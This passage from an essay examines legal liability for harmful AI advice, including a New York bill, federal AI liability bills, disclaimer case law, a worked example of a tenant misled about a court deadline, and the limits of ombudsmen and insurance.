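New York's bill S7263 would make the business that runs a chatbot liable for actual losses when the chatbot gives substantive advice, including legal advice, that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill is usually described as a measure against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, but it would also apply to chatbots that don't. The business could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to software. A developer that only licensed its model to the business would not be liable, so OpenAI would be liable for ChatGPT but not for a start-up's legal assistant built on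 the same model. The bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless it passes first.

Two federal bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue both developers and deployers of AI under a federal product liability law for harms that include financial injury. The RISE Act would protect developers from civil claims when a professional such as a lawyer or doctor uses their AI to serve a client, provided that the developer publishes enough about how the system works and where it fails. The professional would remain liable, which is reasonable if the published information lets a reviewer predict the errors, but would make Elish's concern more serious if a reviewer had one minute per answer. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

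### Disclaimers and the consumer's own responsibility

Developers use their terms to try to settle in advance who answers for harm. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American consumers capped its liability at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever was greater. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government says that telling users to consult a professional also makes malpractice claims harder, because such claims require some kind of agreement to give the client legal advice.

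That agreement can be informal when the adviser is a lawyer. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe*, a Minnesota case from 1980, a woman asked a lawyer about her husband's paralysis after hospital treatment. He told her he did not think they had a case, charged nothing and did not mention the two-year limit for suing. She did not consult another lawyer until a year later, and the limit passed. The couple won about $650,000 because a reasonable person would have relied on the advice, which is how Pierga describes the court's test. Pierga suggests that ChatGPT would have failed the same test if it had been a person. But the test determines when a lawyer owes a duty to a client, and no court has extended it to software.

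In English law, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) established that someone who makes a careless statement can be liable for the financial loss it causes, but the claimant lost because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". In *Smith v Bush* (1989), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. The judges considered whether she could realistically have paid for separate advice, how difficult the surveyor's task was and who could more easily bear or insure the loss.

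Those questions would help a tenant who paid for a specialist housing assistant. They would help her less if she had used a free general chatbot, because its developer could argue that it never took on the task of advising her. Consumer law in the UK and the EU can also invalidate unfair terms, but invalidating a disclaimer does not by itself prove that the developer was careless.

Courts already hold people responsible for what they file. Pierga reports that a Missouri court ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 over an appeal that cited invented cases, and that a self-represented litigant in Michigan had to pay $2,900. In January 2026 a federal appeals court declined to punish another such litigant but said that people without lawyers must still "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy. The rule makes sense for citations, because a litigant can check whether a case exists and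 the other side has to spend time and money dealing with fake ones. It is harsher when the chatbot has misread a real case, because the litigant may have no way to tell.

### A missed deadline under three designs

Suppose a landlord in England sues a former tenant for £3,000 over damage to the flat. The tenant has 14 days to respond, but an AI service tells her she has 28, which is true only if she first acknowledges the claim. On day 20 she learns that the landlord has obtained judgment without a hearing.

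She can ask the court to cancel the judgment if her defence has a real prospect of success and she applies promptly. The fee is about £300. If the court agrees, she loses the fee and her time. If it refuses, she owes £3,000 and costs, and the judgment will stay on a public register for six years unless she pays within a month.

To recover that money, she must prove what the service told her, that it owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that she would have responded in time if it had advised her correctly, and that her defence had some value. The designs differ mainly in how she proves carelessness.

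| | Full review | Routed review, answer not flagged | General chatbot, no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness to prove | The reviewer approved a date that a competent adviser would have corrected | The provider released deadline answers unreviewed although it knew, or should have known, the risk | The developer designed or sold the chatbot carelessly, and owed her a duty despite its terms |
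| Most useful records | The draft, what the reviewer saw, time spent, changes made | The risk score, threshold, topic rules and earlier audits | Her own copy of the chat, the model version and the terms |
| Who could pay | The provider or its insurer | The provider or its insurer | The developer, if she overcomes its terms |

Under full review, the claim is fairly simple, because a housing adviser should know the 14-day limit. If the reviewer never saw the date on the court papers, the provider is still at fault because its process did not collect it.

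Under routed review, nobody made a mistake about this particular tenant, so the dispute is over the provider's threshold for sending answers to a reviewer. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by its size. The formula for routing is the same, except that it includes the reviewer's catch rate. If a review costs £4, a reviewer catches 90% of wrong deadlines and each wrong deadline costs £1,800, review is worthwhile when more than about one answer in 400 is wrong. English courts weigh the same factors without a formula. On these figures, a provider whose own audits had found one wrong deadline in every 100 answers would struggle to defend its decision not to review. It could lose the case because of its audit records, but without any records it could not show that it had taken care.

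The £1,800 is the value of the lost defence. If the tenant had a 60% chance of defeating the claim, an English court could award 60% of £3,000. Many American courts would instead ask whether she would probably have won, and award the full £3,000 if her chance was 60% but nothing if it was 40%.

In each case the provider can point out that the court papers stated the 14-day limit. A judge could reduce her compensation for ignoring it, although that argument is weaker against someone who asked an adviser because she found the papers confusing.

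A consumer's chat log may also help her opponent. On the same day in February 2026, one American court allowed prosecutors to use a defendant's conversations with Claude, while another protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman who was representing herself. Stanford Law School attributes the different outcomes partly to the woman acting as her own lawyer.

### Ombudsmen, insurance and people with no redress

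Few people will go to court over £1,800, but an ombudsman is free to the consumer and can decide a complaint on what is fair, without requiring full legal proof. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints against FCA-authorised firms, whether a person or software gave the advice, and can award more than £400,000. If the firm has failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay up to £85,000 for bad investment advice. The Legal Ombudsman can award up to £50,000 against regulated lawyers in England and Wales, but it does not cover unregulated companies that sell legal advice. Anyone may also set up as a tax adviser without joining an ombudsman or compensation scheme.

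Insurance often determines whether a provider can pay. The SRA requires law firms to have at least £2 million or £3 million of cover, depending on their structure. It also limits what insurers may exclude, so an insurer can't refuse a client's negligence claim merely because the firm used AI. Investment advisers must also be insured, but their policies can contain more exclusions. In the US, only Oregon and Idaho require most lawyers in private practice to have malpractice insurance.

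Some insurers have started to withdraw cover for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability cover. A start-up whose policy contains such an exclusion may have only its own money to pay a claim.

Insurers have reason to worry because software can repeat one mistake thousands of times. If an outdated rule cost 2,000 clients £3,000 each, they would be owed £6 million. Many professional policies treat claims with a common cause as one claim, so if the policy's limit were £3 million per claim, those clients might have to share that amount. A provider that finds the mistake after 50 answers protects later clients and leaves more money for the first 50.

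Someone who relied on a general chatbot has none of these routes. No ombudsman or compensation scheme covers the advice, although about a third of the young investors in the FCA's survey expected compensation. The user would have to sue the developer, which may be based abroad. By then, the user often has no copy of the conversation, and the developer has often replaced the model. For a loss of £1,800, a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth, so the user would probably have to bring the case alone.
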